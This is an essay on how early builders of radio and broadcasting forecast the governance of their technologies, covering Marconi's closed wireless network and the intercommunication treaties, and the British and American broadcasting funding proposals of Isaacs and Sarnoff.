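# How well early technology builders predicted the governance their inventions needed

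## Five technologies and how to judge their builders' predictions

People who build a new technology often have views on how others should govern it. Inventors, scientists and managers put forward proposals for radio, nuclear fission, recombinant DNA, cryptography and the internet, in some cases years before any law or agency dealt with their work. Governance here means the laws, treaties, agencies, standards and professional rules that decide who may use a technology and how. Comparing the early proposals with the institutions that emerged gives some idea of how much the builders foresaw. It also bears on the harder question of whether their successes and mistakes came mainly from what they knew or from what they hoped.

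While a technology is new, its design is easy to change but its effects are hard to see. Once the effects are plain, change is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in 1980. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, finds it in the history of the internet, where a different early design for the domain name system might have made censorship harder. An accurate forecast from a builder is therefore valuable because it comes while the design is still easy to change.

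### The five technologies

Radio carries signals through the air as electromagnetic waves. At first it carried only Morse code, and later speech and music. Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I* (2005) dates radio to 1896, the year Guglielmo Marconi applied for his first patent in Britain.

Nuclear fission splits a heavy atomic nucleus, such as uranium's, and releases energy that can be used in a power station or a bomb. Chemists in Berlin discovered it at the end of 1938, and the United States dropped the first nuclear weapons in August 1945.

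Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining segments from different organisms, so that a bacterium, for example, can carry an animal's gene. The technique dates from the early 1970s.

Cryptography turns a message into a form that only the holder of the right key can read. It is ancient, but by Vermeer's account American governments had a near-monopoly on the field until the 1970s, when academic researchers invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secrets.

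The internet joins computer networks of different designs through a shared set of technical rules. Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn published those rules in 1974. In 1995 the US National Science Foundation stopped funding the internet's backbone and left it to private companies.

### Who counts as a builder

A builder is an inventor, scientist, engineer or manager who helped to create a technology. Each builder's role matters because different roles bring different incentives and knowledge. An inventor with a patent earns money if the technology spreads on certain terms. A research scientist may care more about the freedom to experiment and publish. Managers answer to shareholders or a government, and often know things about costs, supplies and rivals that the scientists don't. Some people, such as Marconi, held two of these roles at once.

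Treating company managers and academics as one group would hide whether building a technology affects how people predict its future. If the managers turn out to be more optimistic, that might reflect their salaries rather than anything about building things. There is some reason to expect them to be more optimistic. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, found a stronger optimism bias among top experts in business than among those in universities or public administration.

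### Proposals and forecasts

A proposal is what a builder said should be set up, and a forecast is what a builder said would happen, whether or not they wanted it. *Maybe there's a pattern here?*, by the blogger dynomight, includes an example of each. Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, said in 1876 that he wished to produce something so destructive that wars would become impossible. This is a forecast about the effect of a weapon, and later events can count for or against it. Alberto Santos-Dumont, the Brazilian aviation pioneer, made a proposal when he appealed to the League of Nations after the First World War to ban aircraft as weapons. The appeal's failure alone does not show whether he expected the League to agree or thought the attempt was worth making even though it was unlikely to succeed.

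Most proposals imply forecasts. Anyone who recommends a corps of inspectors presumably thinks that inspectors could find something and that governments would let them in. We can judge such assumptions like any other forecast if the builder stated them, but guessing at unstated ones is risky.

Builders can help bring about the governance they predict, so the adoption of a proposal does not by itself show that its builder predicted well. *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (Rochberg, 1967) defines a self-affecting prediction as one that reaches people who could plausibly change the event in question. A celebrated scientist's advice to a government fits that definition very well. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) describes how a person believes that something is so, acts on the belief, and makes it so by acting. Suppose a biologist believes that a committee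 of experts will end up regulating her field. If she drafts the committee's rules and lobbies for it, and the committee is then set up, her belief will have come true mostly because she held it.

Biggs distinguishes the cases by asking whether the outcome would change if the belief did. The biologist foresaw the committee if the legislature would have created it whatever she thought, and she caused it if the legislature would otherwise have created nothing or a licensing agency. Biggs reserves the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for cases in which at least some of the people involved mistake the direction of cause. A biologist who spent two years lobbying is unlikely to make that mistake, though her admirers fifty years later might. Better evidence of foresight comes after adoption, when it becomes clear whether the institution could do what its author said it would.

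The reverse error is to dismiss a proposal because nobody adopted it. The League never imposed the ban Santos-Dumont proposed, and in 1932 he saw aircraft in combat near his home in Brazil. He was right about the need, but seeing it took little foresight, since the First World War had already shown what aircraft could do.

Warnings are also hard to judge, because a good one may prevent what it describes. An unfulfilled warning is clearly a mistake only if people did little in response. President John F. Kennedy predicted that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. By Vermeer's count, only ten have ever acquired them. Kennedy may have overestimated how many governments wanted a bomb, or fears like his may have helped bring about the non-proliferation treaty of 1968, in which case his forecast failed partly because people acted on those fears.

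### Five questions and four marks

A prediction about governance has several parts, and a builder can get one right and another badly wrong. Five questions separate them.

| Question | What a builder must have done to be right |
|---|---|
| Harm | Named the kind of damage that later occurred, or that others later had to work to prevent |
| Pace | Given a time, for the spread of the technology or for a rival to catch up, that was close enough to plan by |
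| Control point | Identified the material, device, licence or list through which someone could in practice control the technology |
| Institution | Described a body or a set of rules much like the one that emerged |
| Agreement | Judged correctly whether the governments, companies or scientists concerned would accept it |

The control point is the least familiar of the five. Vermeer argues that effective governance usually concentrates on physical things, because knowledge and software are much harder to hold back. Inspectors can count and weigh uranium, but nobody can lock up an encryption method once a short article has described it. Whether a technology has a usable control point is largely a technical matter, so builders ought to have had an advantage in predicting it.

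The possible marks are right, partly right, wrong and not addressed. "Partly right" covers, for example, a builder who foresaw the correct harm but blamed the wrong culprit, or who predicted the correct agency but gave it powers it never received. "Not addressed" means that the builder made no claim on the point. This does not count as an error, though it would be worth knowing if builders of every kind were silent on the same question. The marks apply to what people said or wrote at the time, not to later memoirs, which are evidence of what the writer remembered or wanted others to remember.

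Richard Gatling, who invented the first practical machine gun, is an example of how this works and why dates matter. He patented the gun on 4 November 1862, during the Civil War. American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling And His Gun* quotes a letter in which he recalled living in Indianapolis in 1861 and watching troops leave for the front and come back wounded, sick or dead. He wrote that most of the dead had died of illness, and that it had occurred to him that a gun which could "enable one man to do as much battle duty as a hundred" would largely remove the need for large armies, and so reduce exposure to battle and disease.

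Gatling's gun did not shrink armies as he had hoped. The armies of the First World War had millions of men, and their generals sent them in frontal attacks against machine guns, by then of Hiram Maxim's more advanced type. Gatling therefore gets "wrong" on harm. He gets "not addressed" on the other four questions because he gave no date for the change and proposed no governance, such as a treaty, a licence or a limit on sales.

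Even the one mark needs a caveat. dynomight dates the quotation to 1861, but HistoryNet dates it to 1877, and American Heritage places the letter twelve years after the war. Gatling was describing his motive from memory while he had a gun to sell. He had offered it to foreign governments and, according to American Heritage, to the Confederacy. In August 1877, after that summer's strike, his company wrote to the president of the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad, suggesting that the railroad prepare to meet violence with superior force. The blog Harry's Place reproduced that letter in 2013 under the title *One Gatling with a full supply of ammunition, can clear a street*. If the transcript is faithful, Gatling wrote of his hope for fewer casualties in the same year that his company tried to sell guns for use against strikers, though he may have been sincere about both.

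### Knowledge, optimism and two rivals

Inside knowledge is the technical or secret information that builders had and outsiders lacked. If it mattered most, builders should predict harm, pace and the control point well, because all three depend heavily on how the technology works. They should do worse on institutions and agreement, where a physicist has no obvious advantage over a diplomat. Among builders of the same technology, a scientist with access to classified results should predict better than an equally clever colleague without it.

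Optimism is a tendency to expect better outcomes, or easier agreement, than the evidence supports. If optimism explains the builders' errors, they should have underrated the harm and expected governments and competitors to come to terms sooner than they did. Builders who merely lacked information should have been sometimes too gloomy and sometimes too cheerful. A builder who predicted a disaster that never threatened, or a refusal where agreement came easily, is therefore evidence against the optimism explanation.

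Being too optimistic about pace can mean expecting development to go faster or slower than it does, depending on the case. An engineer who promised a product in two years and delivered it in ten was too optimistic, and so was a weapons designer who expected a rival to need twenty years and saw the rival finish in five.

Both explanations predict that builders will understand the technology well but be naive about politics, so finding that pattern would do little to show which explanation is right. Less typical cases are more informative. Technical forecasts that are consistently too hopeful favour optimism as the explanation, because builders had the information to answer technical questions. Political forecasts that err in both directions suggest that builders did not know enough about politics.

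There are at least two other possible explanations for builders' errors, and one is commercial interest. Pew Research Center observes that people who predict the consequences of a new technology often hope to profit from it. Their errors should favour whatever is profitable to predict. When that is good news, as it often is, commercial interest is hard to distinguish from optimism. The two can be told apart where alarm is profitable, as it can be for a firm that sells protection, and among builders with no money at stake.

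The other possible explanation is lack of political power. A builder could judge every question correctly and still see a good plan fail because a president, a parliament or a general preferred something else. But lack of power doesn't excuse a wrong forecast. A scientist who expected governments to agree misjudged them if they refused, however little influence the scientist had.

### Hindsight and the survival of documents

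Anyone who judges these predictions today knows how things turned out, and it is difficult to set that knowledge aside. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the classic experiments on this problem in 1975, and a journal reprinted the paper as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. His subjects, mostly students in Israel, read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Some accounts ended by stating that one of the outcomes had happened, whether or not it had. Without that sentence, subjects in one group gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Across 24 such comparisons, subjects always gave an outcome a higher chance when told it had happened, and its odds roughly doubled on average.

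Fischhoff's subjects also judged the importance of facts by the outcome they believed had happened. Those who believed that the British had won gave much more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after early defeats than those who believed that the Gurkhas had won. A reader of old memoranda can make the same mistake by noticing the one prediction that came true and dismissing the nine around it that did not as padding.

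The strength of the effect is somewhat uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the work. One in 2021, with 890 participants, succeeded, and two in 2024 and 2025 failed. The successful attempt covered the experiment in which people had to answer as though they did not know the outcome, which a historian of forecasts also has to do.

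One safeguard is to recall what else looked possible at the time. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* recounts that in 1893 Theodore Puskas, an entrepreneur in Hungary, started a service that delivered news, stock prices and concerts by telephone, and it gained more than six thousand subscribers. Drawing up rules for telephone programmes would have been sensible then, although radio later made such rules pointless.

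The surviving documents are not a fair sample either. People reprint predictions that proved prophetic or amusingly wrong and neglect the dull, half-right ones. Historians can see a classified forecast only if an official releases it. Fame also affects which technologies get studied. Vermeer selected fission, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering chiefly because influential people were already proposing to copy parts of their governance for artificial intelligence. So even if well-known builders of well-known technologies were usually right, that would not show that builders in general predict well.

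## Wireless telegraphy, 1896–1914: Marconi's closed network and the duty to connect

Before 1896 a ship out of sight of land could not telegraph anyone. Within a few years Guglielmo Marconi's company had stations on both sides of the Atlantic and sets aboard many large liners. The company allowed its operators to exchange ordinary messages only with other Marconi stations. Over the decade after 1902, governments established the opposite rule, intercommunication, which required stations to exchange messages with stations using another maker's equipment.

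### Sparks and interference

A spark transmitter built up electric charge on an aerial wire until the voltage was high enough for a spark to jump a small gap. While the spark lasted, the charge surged back and forth and the aerial sent out a burst of radio waves. The operator held down a key for a short run of sparks to make a Morse dot and a longer run to make a dash.

In the simplest sets, the aerial lost nearly all its energy in an oscillation or two. A burst that short has no single wavelength, much as a clap has no single pitch. As a rough rule, a burst of N oscillations spreads over a band of frequencies about 1/N as wide as its central frequency. At a wavelength of 300 metres, which corresponds to a frequency of a million cycles per second, a burst of two oscillations covers about 500,000 cycles per second, and a burst of twenty covers about 50,000. Simple stations within range of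 each other therefore interfered almost regardless of the wavelengths they were meant to use.

Early receivers were no more selective and would record any strong enough burst, whoever had sent it. In a lecture of June 1902, republished by the Society of Wireless Pioneers (2023), Marconi described the coherer, a detector that normally blocked the current from a battery. When waves reached it, its resistance fell to between 100 and 500 ohms, letting the current work a relay and a recorder. A small hammer tapped the coherer to reset it.

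Marconi patented his remedy in 1900 as British patent 7777. He moved the spark out of the aerial and into a separate circuit that lost energy more slowly. A transformer passed the energy to the aerial circuit, and he tuned both circuits, along with two more in the receiver, to the same natural frequency. Each burst now lasted for more oscillations and took up a narrower band of frequencies, and the receiver responded best to the band it was tuned to.

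Tuning helped well-adjusted stations work side by side. It could not keep messages secret, because anyone could tune a receiver to the same wavelength. It also gave little protection against a powerful untuned transmitter nearby, since a strong enough electrical jolt will set any tuned circuit oscillating.

### Marconi's claims and Maskelyne's test

Marconi's early claims for tuning were fairly careful. In his May 1901 paper, *Syntonic Wireless Telegraphy* (available from Tesla Universe), he wrote that a sender could reach any one of several differently tuned stations "without danger of the message being picked up by the other stations". He was bolder with his shareholders in February 1902. According to the historian Hong's *Wireless*, he told them that he could signal across the Atlantic without disturbing ships' wireless or, under ordinary conditions, being disturbed by it. He also challenged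 two eminent critics, the engineer William Preece and the physicist Oliver Lodge, to intercept his messages within about a week, using one of his own stations or a ship. *The Electrician*, a trade journal, called the terms unfair, and neither man accepted.

Nevil Maskelyne, a stage magician and self-taught electrician, picked up signals in 1902 from Marconi's big station at Poldhu in Cornwall. He was 18 miles away at Porthcurno and at first used an aerial only 25 feet high. He published the tapes. The company called them forgeries, but Marconi later conceded that someone had tapped his signals and said that he had not been trying to keep them secret. *History's first public hack* quotes him telling a London newspaper in February 1903 that "no other that is not similarly tuned can tap my messages". Taken literally, this meant that any similarly tuned receiver could listen.

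Marconi and his scientific adviser, John Ambrose Fleming of University College London, then arranged an interference test. On 18 March 1903 Poldhu and a small station 100 metres away, with a hundredth of its power, sent different messages at the same time. Two receivers at the Lizard, six miles off, each tuned to one of the stations, recorded them separately. Marconi read all eight of the small station's messages without a mistake. The result was good evidence that two tuned Marconi transmitters could work side by side, but weaker evidence about anyone else's transmitters. No independent witness had examined the received messages. When Marconi reported the success to his shareholders, he added the condition that all the stations must have his company's equipment.

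On 4 June Fleming lectured on tuning at the Royal Institution in London, where he was to receive a message from Marconi. Maskelyne set up a simple transmitter in his father's theatre nearby. Shortly before the message was due, Fleming's assistant heard the projector lamp ticking out the word "rats" in Morse code. The receiver then printed a rhyme about a young fellow of Italy who had "diddled the public quite prettily". The signals stopped just in time for the official message, and Fleming, who was rather deaf, only found out about them afterwards.

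Fleming complained to the newspapers of a cowardly attempt to wreck his lecture. Maskelyne admitted responsibility and replied, in a letter preserved in Papers Past's *Interesting Marconigrams*, that "a simple untuned radiator upsets the 'tuned' Marconi receivers". He was not neutral, since he had tried and failed to develop a rival system for Lloyd's, the London insurance market, before Lloyd's signed with Marconi, and according to New a cable company had hired him for the earlier interceptions. But he was plainly right about the receiver, and tuning could not replace rules about who might transmit.

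### The closed network

A shipping line that wanted wireless usually rented a set from Marconi's maritime company. The rent included an operator, who remained a Marconi employee and followed the company's instructions. The ship's messages went through coast stations that belonged to the company or to Lloyd's, which had agreed to use only Marconi equipment and not to answer ships with any other. Marconi operators were supposed to make an exception for emergencies. Few stations would therefore answer the ships of a line that chose a rival's set, and every ship that joined the network gave the next shipowner another reason to join. The American banker and diplomat Waterbury (1903) reported in *The International Preliminary Conference to Formulate Regulations Governing Wireless Telegraphy* that navies could buy sets, but only for a price plus fourteen years of royalties or for a larger sum that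 included the royalties.

Marconi's company had a serious case for refusing its rivals' messages, based partly on patents. A lawyer for a competitor, the National Electric Signaling Company, told the US Senate in 1908 that in his opinion Marconi's company was within its strict legal rights in refusing to communicate with firms it believed were infringing its patents.

Luigi Solari, an Italian naval lieutenant who had helped with Marconi's long-distance trials, made the argument about costs at an international conference in Berlin in 1903. According to the minutes, in ITU's *Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy*, he estimated that Marconi had directed the installation of 45 ordinary coast stations, three high-power stations and sets on 32 merchant ships, at a cost of several million francs. If the company had to serve everyone, he argued, a rival could sell cheap sets to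 shipowners and rely on Marconi's coast stations, which were the expensive part of the service. Solari also doubted that different makers' sets could communicate reliably. He proposed that governments adopt the best existing system for the time being, clearly meaning Marconi's.

German officials replied that the company would lose nothing it had a right to. It would keep its patents, and it would collect a charge on each message from a rival's ship, so more traffic would bring more income. It would give up only the hope of a monopoly. The French delegate, Bordelongue, added that the company seemed to be protecting its equipment sales, since a telegraph business would not normally turn customers away. The Americans likened coast stations to common carriers such as railways, which must accept all customers on equal terms.

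John Lamb of the British Post Office suggested, as a compromise, letting coast stations add a surcharge of up to 50 per cent to messages from ships with another maker's wireless set. This would have helped pay for the stations, but it would also have given shipowners a reason to keep renting from Marconi. The majority rejected the proposal.

### From the *Deutschland* to the Berlin convention

Germany had called the conference because of an incident in 1902. Prince Henry, the Kaiser's brother, sailed to the United States on a German liner with Marconi equipment and came home on another, the *Deutschland*, which had a German set. According to Waterbury, staff at the Marconi station on the Isle of Wight at first communicated with the ship, then learned that the ship had a rival's apparatus and refused to take a message. If so, the two makers' equipment worked together until the operator stopped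 the exchange.

Delegates from Germany, Austria, Hungary, France, Russia, Spain and the United States signed the Berlin protocol of August 1903, which would have required coast stations to serve ships "without distinction as to the systems of wireless telegraphy used". Alexander Popov, who signed for Russia, built radios himself, and a French firm manufactured his designs in competition with Marconi. Italy refused to sign because its contracts with Marconi bound it to use his system and keep details of his installations secret. Britain entered a general reservation. Its delegate, Lamb, explained that his government had no legal power over messages to ships beyond its territorial waters, and that Parliament would be reluctant to harm a company that had built its stations lawfully. In 1904, Parliament gave the Post Office control of wireless within the United Kingdom.

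Twenty-seven countries met in Berlin in October 1906 to write a binding treaty. Its central provision, Article 3, obliged coast stations and ships to "exchange wireless telegrams without distinction of the wireless telegraph system adopted" (U.S. Navy Department, *International Wireless Telegraph Convention*, 1907). Article 8 required operators to avoid disturbing other stations "as far as possible", and Article 9 gave "absolute priority to calls of distress from ships".

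The American delegation answered the claim that different systems could not work together by pointing out that the US Navy was using eight of them and had obtained its best results by combining parts from several. Britain resisted Article 3, then accepted it in return for an exemption that let a government excuse particular coast stations from the duty if it opened others nearby that would serve everyone. Another clause permitted equipment that was inherently unable to communicate with other systems, but not devices added solely to prevent communication.

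The Americans also wanted ships to answer one another. Tower (1906), in *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State*, reported that the chief British delegate promised to fight this proposal "tooth and nail". At first only the United States supported it. The American delegates cited the steamer *Vaterland*, which had withheld information from a government vessel searching for a drifting wreck that endangered other ships. Britain offered to accept the duty for messages about saving life and property, but the Americans refused to narrow it. The conference eventually approved the full duty and put it in a separate agreement, so that Britain and Italy could sign the main treaty without breaking their contracts with Marconi. Britain, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Persia and Portugal did not sign the separate agreement, but the other 21 countries did.

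### The American delay, the *Titanic* and the laws of 1912

The treaty met strong resistance in the United States, although American delegates had done much to shape it. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) describes the Senate hearings of January 1908. John Griggs, a former Attorney General and then president of the American Marconi company, argued that compulsory exchange amounted to "taking the property of the Marconi Company" without adequate compensation. Officials answered that a duty limited to distress calls would leave each operator to judge what was urgent. The Republican senators left the treaty in committee while the Navy watched how the companies behaved.

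The closed network was weakening by then. The British Post Office bought the company's British coast stations in 1909. A US law of 1910 required many passenger ships to carry wireless sets installed by a company that agreed to exchange messages with other systems. On 3 April 1912 the Senate at last consented to the Berlin treaty.

The *Titanic* sank twelve days later. The ship's operators worked for Marconi, and so did the operator on the *Californian*, which was close enough to see its distress rockets. He had gone to bed before the first distress call. The *Carpathia*, which also had Marconi wireless, rescued about 700 people. The disaster made a stronger case for keeping a continuous watch at sea and for restraining amateurs, whom many people blamed for confusing the news from the wreck, than for the duty to connect. That duty was already well established, and neither incompatible equipment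 nor a refusal to connect had caused the loss of life.

At an international conference in London on 5 July 1912, Britain, Italy and other countries signed a new convention that brought the duty of ships to answer one another into the main treaty. In *The International Radiotelegraph Convention of Washington, 1927*, Slee (1928), a manager in Marconi's maritime company, dated the end of "no-intercommunication" to the earlier Berlin meeting. Slee described it as the birth of the principle that wireless is a universal means of communication and not a private one.

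The US Radio Act followed on 13 August. It banned operating a station without a federal licence, "revocable for cause", and repeated the duty to exchange messages with stations using any maker's equipment. The Act confined most amateurs to wavelengths of 200 metres or less. It also limited how fast the waves in each burst could die away, which in effect required reasonably sharp tuning. Congress was thinking of messages between stations, not of public broadcasting, for which the Marconi Company proposed a British scheme in 1922.

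### Marconi's marks

| Question | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Partly right | He recognised interference and interception as dangers, but maintained that his tuning had dealt with them |
| Pace | Not addressed | He presented tuning as ready for use, but gave no date for the spread of wireless or for rivals to catch up |
| Control point | Partly right | In 1903 he said he would accept a licence that the government could revoke if he disturbed naval stations or land telegraphs, but he relied mainly on his patented apparatus |
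| Institution | Wrong | He expected safe working among stations that all had his company's equipment, whereas the treaties opened the stations to every maker |
| Agreement | Not addressed | He made no clear forecast of whether governments would accept a closed network |

The errors about tuning may have been partly honest optimism. Marconi had seen tuning work in his own tests, and it would have been rash to offer the government a revocable licence while privately expecting Poldhu to jam the Navy. But engineers who knew the subject and had no sets to sell were more cautious at the time. John Gavey, engineer-in-chief of the British Post Office, told the 1903 conference that sharply tuned systems "have not been thoroughly tested", even though his own delegation was defending Marconi's commercial position. Karl Strecker of the German post office described perfect tuning as a hope for the future.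 Walter Massie, another manufacturer, was among the more hopeful in the Senate hearings of 1908. He wrote that inventors expected to overcome interference before long and that a treaty would remove their reason to try.

Commercial interest seems to explain this pattern better than general optimism among people who understood radio, although Gavey and Strecker worked for governments that had their own reasons to want control. The refusal to connect is easier to explain because it did not depend on any forecast about tuning. The Isle of Wight operator enforced it after the two makers' sets had made contact.

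## Broadcasting, 1916–1934: who should run it and who should pay

The wireless treaties dealt with messages between stations. Broadcasting sends speech and music to anyone with a receiver, so rules about which stations must answer each other were of little use. Someone had to decide who would run the stations and who would pay for programmes that anyone could receive for free.

Within weeks of each other in 1922, two radio executives proposed similar ways to run and fund broadcasting. Godfrey Isaacs, managing director of Marconi's company in Britain, proposed a single broadcaster that the equipment makers would own together. David Sarnoff, general manager of the Radio Corporation of America, proposed a national public service company funded by 2% of radio sales. Britain soon had a broadcaster much like the one Isaacs proposed. American broadcasting came to depend on advertising, which Sarnoff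 had not mentioned in his proposal.

### Sarnoff's radio music box

Sarnoff had already forecast demand. In a memo to Edward Nally, his superior, he described a "Radio Music Box" that would sit on a parlour table and pick up concerts, lectures and baseball scores from a transmitter 25 to 50 miles away. He thought it could sell for about $75. The United States had some 15 million families, and if a million of them (7%) bought one, sales would total $75 million. The company would arrange the music and lectures and earn its money mainly by selling the sets.

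Sarnoff dated the idea to 1915 or 1916, but the detailed text may be later. According to the website United States Early Radio History, RCA supplied the text to the historian Gleason Archer, who published it in 1938 without having seen the original. A search of Sarnoff's papers found a short November 1916 note that mentioned a "music box scheme", but the earliest detailed version it found was in a January 1920 report. Even if the idea dates from 1916, Sarnoff was probably building on broadcasts he knew about, because by that autumn the inventor Lee de Forest was broadcasting daily from a station in New York, where Sarnoff lived.

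Sarnoff's figure of one million turned out to be low. RCA's *Announcing the National Broadcasting Company, Inc* (1926) put the number of homes with radios at 5 million. This is only mild evidence against the idea that people who sell a technology always exaggerate its prospects, because Sarnoff offered the million as an illustration and, in the text Archer printed, gave no date for reaching it.

### Isaacs's single broadcaster

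In Britain both transmitters and receivers needed a Post Office licence. The Post Office stopped experimental broadcasts in 1920 but let Marconi's company resume them in February 1922, for half an hour a week. By April, 24 firms had applied to transmit. Officials decided to allow stations in eight cities, to license only manufacturers and to forbid advertising. They then called the trade to a private meeting on 18 May to settle the details. *Marconi Proposes* (Prosser, 2018) reconstructs the meeting from a transcript that historians had long believed did not exist.

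Twenty companies said they wanted licences, and the discussion was at first about how to share out wavelengths and hours. One official suggested giving London five stations. Isaacs then said that each station would cost at least £50 a day to run. The manufacturers could afford that while they were selling plenty of receivers, he said, but "sooner or later" everyone who wanted a set would have one. He proposed that all the licence holders should own one company, which would run every station, and that they should commit to it for two or three years.

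Hugo Hirst, chairman of Britain's General Electric Company (unrelated to the American firm), suggested that the Post Office spend part of its ten-shilling receiving-licence fee on programmes. Isaacs offered to turn the suggestion into a proposal. A reader of *The Times* had suggested much the same thing in April.

At Isaacs's figure of £50 a day per station, eight stations would cost £146,000 a year. The licence fee was ten shillings, or half a pound, so the broadcaster would need 292,000 licence holders to cover that cost if it received the whole fee, and 584,000 if it received half. Broadcasting had barely begun, and the manufacturers would have to put up money first.

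Metropolitan-Vickers, a Manchester manufacturer, objected that programmes would get worse without competition. In reply, Isaacs threatened to make Marconi patents available only to a single scheme. He did not believe that anyone could build an efficient station without them. In June the Postmaster General promised British manufacturers two years' protection from foreign sets, and a week later Metropolitan-Vickers gave way.

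The Post Office did at least as much as Isaacs to keep the new broadcaster at a distance from government. Evelyn Murray, who ran the Post Office and chaired the meeting, said he did not know that the details were any of its business. Isaacs offered the Post Office a seat on the board, and Murray turned it down. Murray was more concerned about news, and the British Broadcasting Company (BBC) was allowed under its first licence to broadcast only news it had bought from named agencies.

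The BBC's funding took a few years to settle. At first listeners had to buy a BBC-marked set from a member firm, or pay ten shillings for an experimenter's licence and build their own. That scheme soon broke down, and a ten-shilling licence for everyone replaced it, with a share going to the BBC. In 1927 a public corporation took over from the manufacturers' company and kept both the fee and the monopoly.

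### Sarnoff's 2% levy

Sarnoff set out his plan on 17 June in a letter to E. W. Rice, honorary chairman of the American company General Electric, which made radio equipment for RCA to sell. The letter, *National Broadcasting Envisaged* (Sarnoff, 1922), began with the problem of collecting money from listeners. A telephone or gas company can disconnect a customer who stops paying, but a broadcaster cannot, because its signal reaches everyone in range. Listeners would always be tempted to stop paying, perhaps on the excuse of poor service, so nobody could safely invest large sums relying on their subscriptions.

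Engineers knew of this difficulty before broadcasting existed. White's *Financing Radio Broadcasting (1898-1927)* quotes the same objection from *The Electrician*, which raised it in January 1898 against Oliver Lodge's idea of using radio to "shout to the world". Marconi thought in 1899 that tuning would solve the problem by letting a news agency reach only its own subscribers, a mistake Sarnoff did not repeat. In the same month as Sarnoff's letter, the columnist Jack Binns suggested scrambling the signal and selling coin-operated sets that could unscramble it. Television companies later did something similar, but nobody tried it for radio at the time.

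A compulsory licence avoids the problem because the state can fine people who own a receiver without a licence, even though it cannot disconnect them. This works if officials can find enough of the unlicensed sets and voters will tolerate it. Sarnoff's argument was only about voluntary payment, so it does not apply to the British scheme.

He concluded that the businesses that profited from broadcasting should pay for it. RCA, its two manufacturers and the other firms it planned to license would each hand over 2% of their gross radio sales. His example used assumed sales for 1923:

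| Payer | Assumed sales | Levy at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| RCA | $20,000,000 | $400,000 |
| General Electric | $8,400,000 (60% of $14,000,000) | $168,000 |
| Westinghouse | $5,600,000 (40% of $14,000,000) | $112,000 |
| Licensed competitors | $5,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | | $780,000 |

The two manufacturers would bill RCA the $14 million for goods that it would resell for $20 million, so the levy would apply to those goods twice. RCA and its partners would pay $680,000 on $20 million of final sales, or 3.4%, while the licensed competitors would pay 2%. In return, RCA would control the broadcasting company, whose board would include representatives of General Electric and Westinghouse and perhaps a few prominent outsiders.

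Sarnoff admitted that $780,000 might not be enough. By late 1925, Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover estimated that a good station could cost $100,000 a year or more to run. At $100,000 each, the levy would have supported seven stations. Sarnoff expected the income to grow with sales. He also thought that wholesalers and dealers might contribute, and that a rich benefactor might even provide an endowment, although he did not rely on one. He wrote that the public would in time value the company as it valued a library.

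### Why the outcomes differed

Both plans came from managers whose firms sold radio equipment, and both put a national service in the hands of one company. The British Post Office could refuse a transmitting licence to anyone outside the scheme and could make listeners pay, whereas the American law of 1912 licensed only transmitters and gave the Commerce Secretary very little power to turn an applicant down. By the end of 1922 there were more than 500 American broadcasting stations.

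RCA therefore had no way to make the whole industry pay. Sarnoff had seen that listeners would take programmes without paying for them, but manufacturers outside RCA's patent licences could also sell sets to those listeners and contribute nothing. A version of the levy became public in August 1922, when a group of manufacturers was considering a tax on its own sales. According to White, the plan proved unpopular and impractical, and people distrusted it because it seemed to give RCA control of both the programmes and the sets.

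The telephone company AT&T planned instead to build one station and lease time on it to anyone. Its publicity department told the trade magazine The Radio Dealer in a letter (*Explains Broadcasting of Advertising Programs*, 1922) that more than sixty businesses in New York City alone had asked to buy transmitters, too many to broadcast without interfering with one another. AT&T's engineers and the Post Office's had noticed the same shortage of wavelengths. AT&T dealt with it much as it dealt with telephone calls, by owning the equipment and charging for its use. Its station WEAF broadcast its first paid programme, a talk promoting an apartment complex, on 28 August 1922.

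Sales were slow at first, partly because other New York stations would carry programmes free. But broadcasting was becoming more expensive as performers wanted fees, music publishers won royalties, and tighter engineering standards required better transmitters. AT&T also used its patent agreements to stop RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse from selling airtime, so their losses grew as their programmes became more ambitious. In 1925 a committee studied whether the three companies could keep broadcasting without advertising and concluded that there was "no way" to do so.

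AT&T then decided to leave broadcasting. RCA bought WEAF for $1 million in 1926 and made it the basis of the National Broadcasting Company (NBC). NBC resembled the company Sarnoff had described four years earlier. It was national, RCA controlled it, and it had an advisory council of twelve public figures. RCA also argued that good programmes would sell sets in the 21 million homes that still had none. But NBC sold airtime, and its network was largely AT&T's old one.

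American stations did run short of money, as Isaacs had warned stations would, but the figure of 21 million shows that the market for receivers was nowhere near full when it happened. They ran short because programmes were becoming more expensive. Sarnoff came closer to predicting this when he wrote that satisfying the public would become much harder once the novelty of radio wore off.

A compulsory fee had supporters in the United States too. In 1925 the magazine *Radio Broadcast* gave a $500 prize to H. D. Kellogg for proposing a tax of $2 on each vacuum tube in a receiver and 50 cents on each crystal, with a federal bureau to spend the proceeds. Almost everyone ignored the proposal. South Carolina taxed radio sets in 1930, though not to pay for programmes, and a federal court struck the tax down the next year for interfering with interstate commerce. Only Congress could have created an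 American licence fee, and it had little reason to charge voters for broadcasts they already received free.

### Hoover's conferences and the Zenith ruling

Hoover tried to manage American radio by consent. He held four national conferences between 1922 and 1925, at which manufacturers, broadcasters, engineers and officials recommended rules. At the first, he called it inconceivable that the country would let so great a service be "drowned in advertising chatter", and the conference recommended a ban on direct advertising but allowed for paid broadcasting to develop under observation. By the third, in 1924, Hoover was saying that listeners would decide about advertising and that he knew of no practical way to make them pay.

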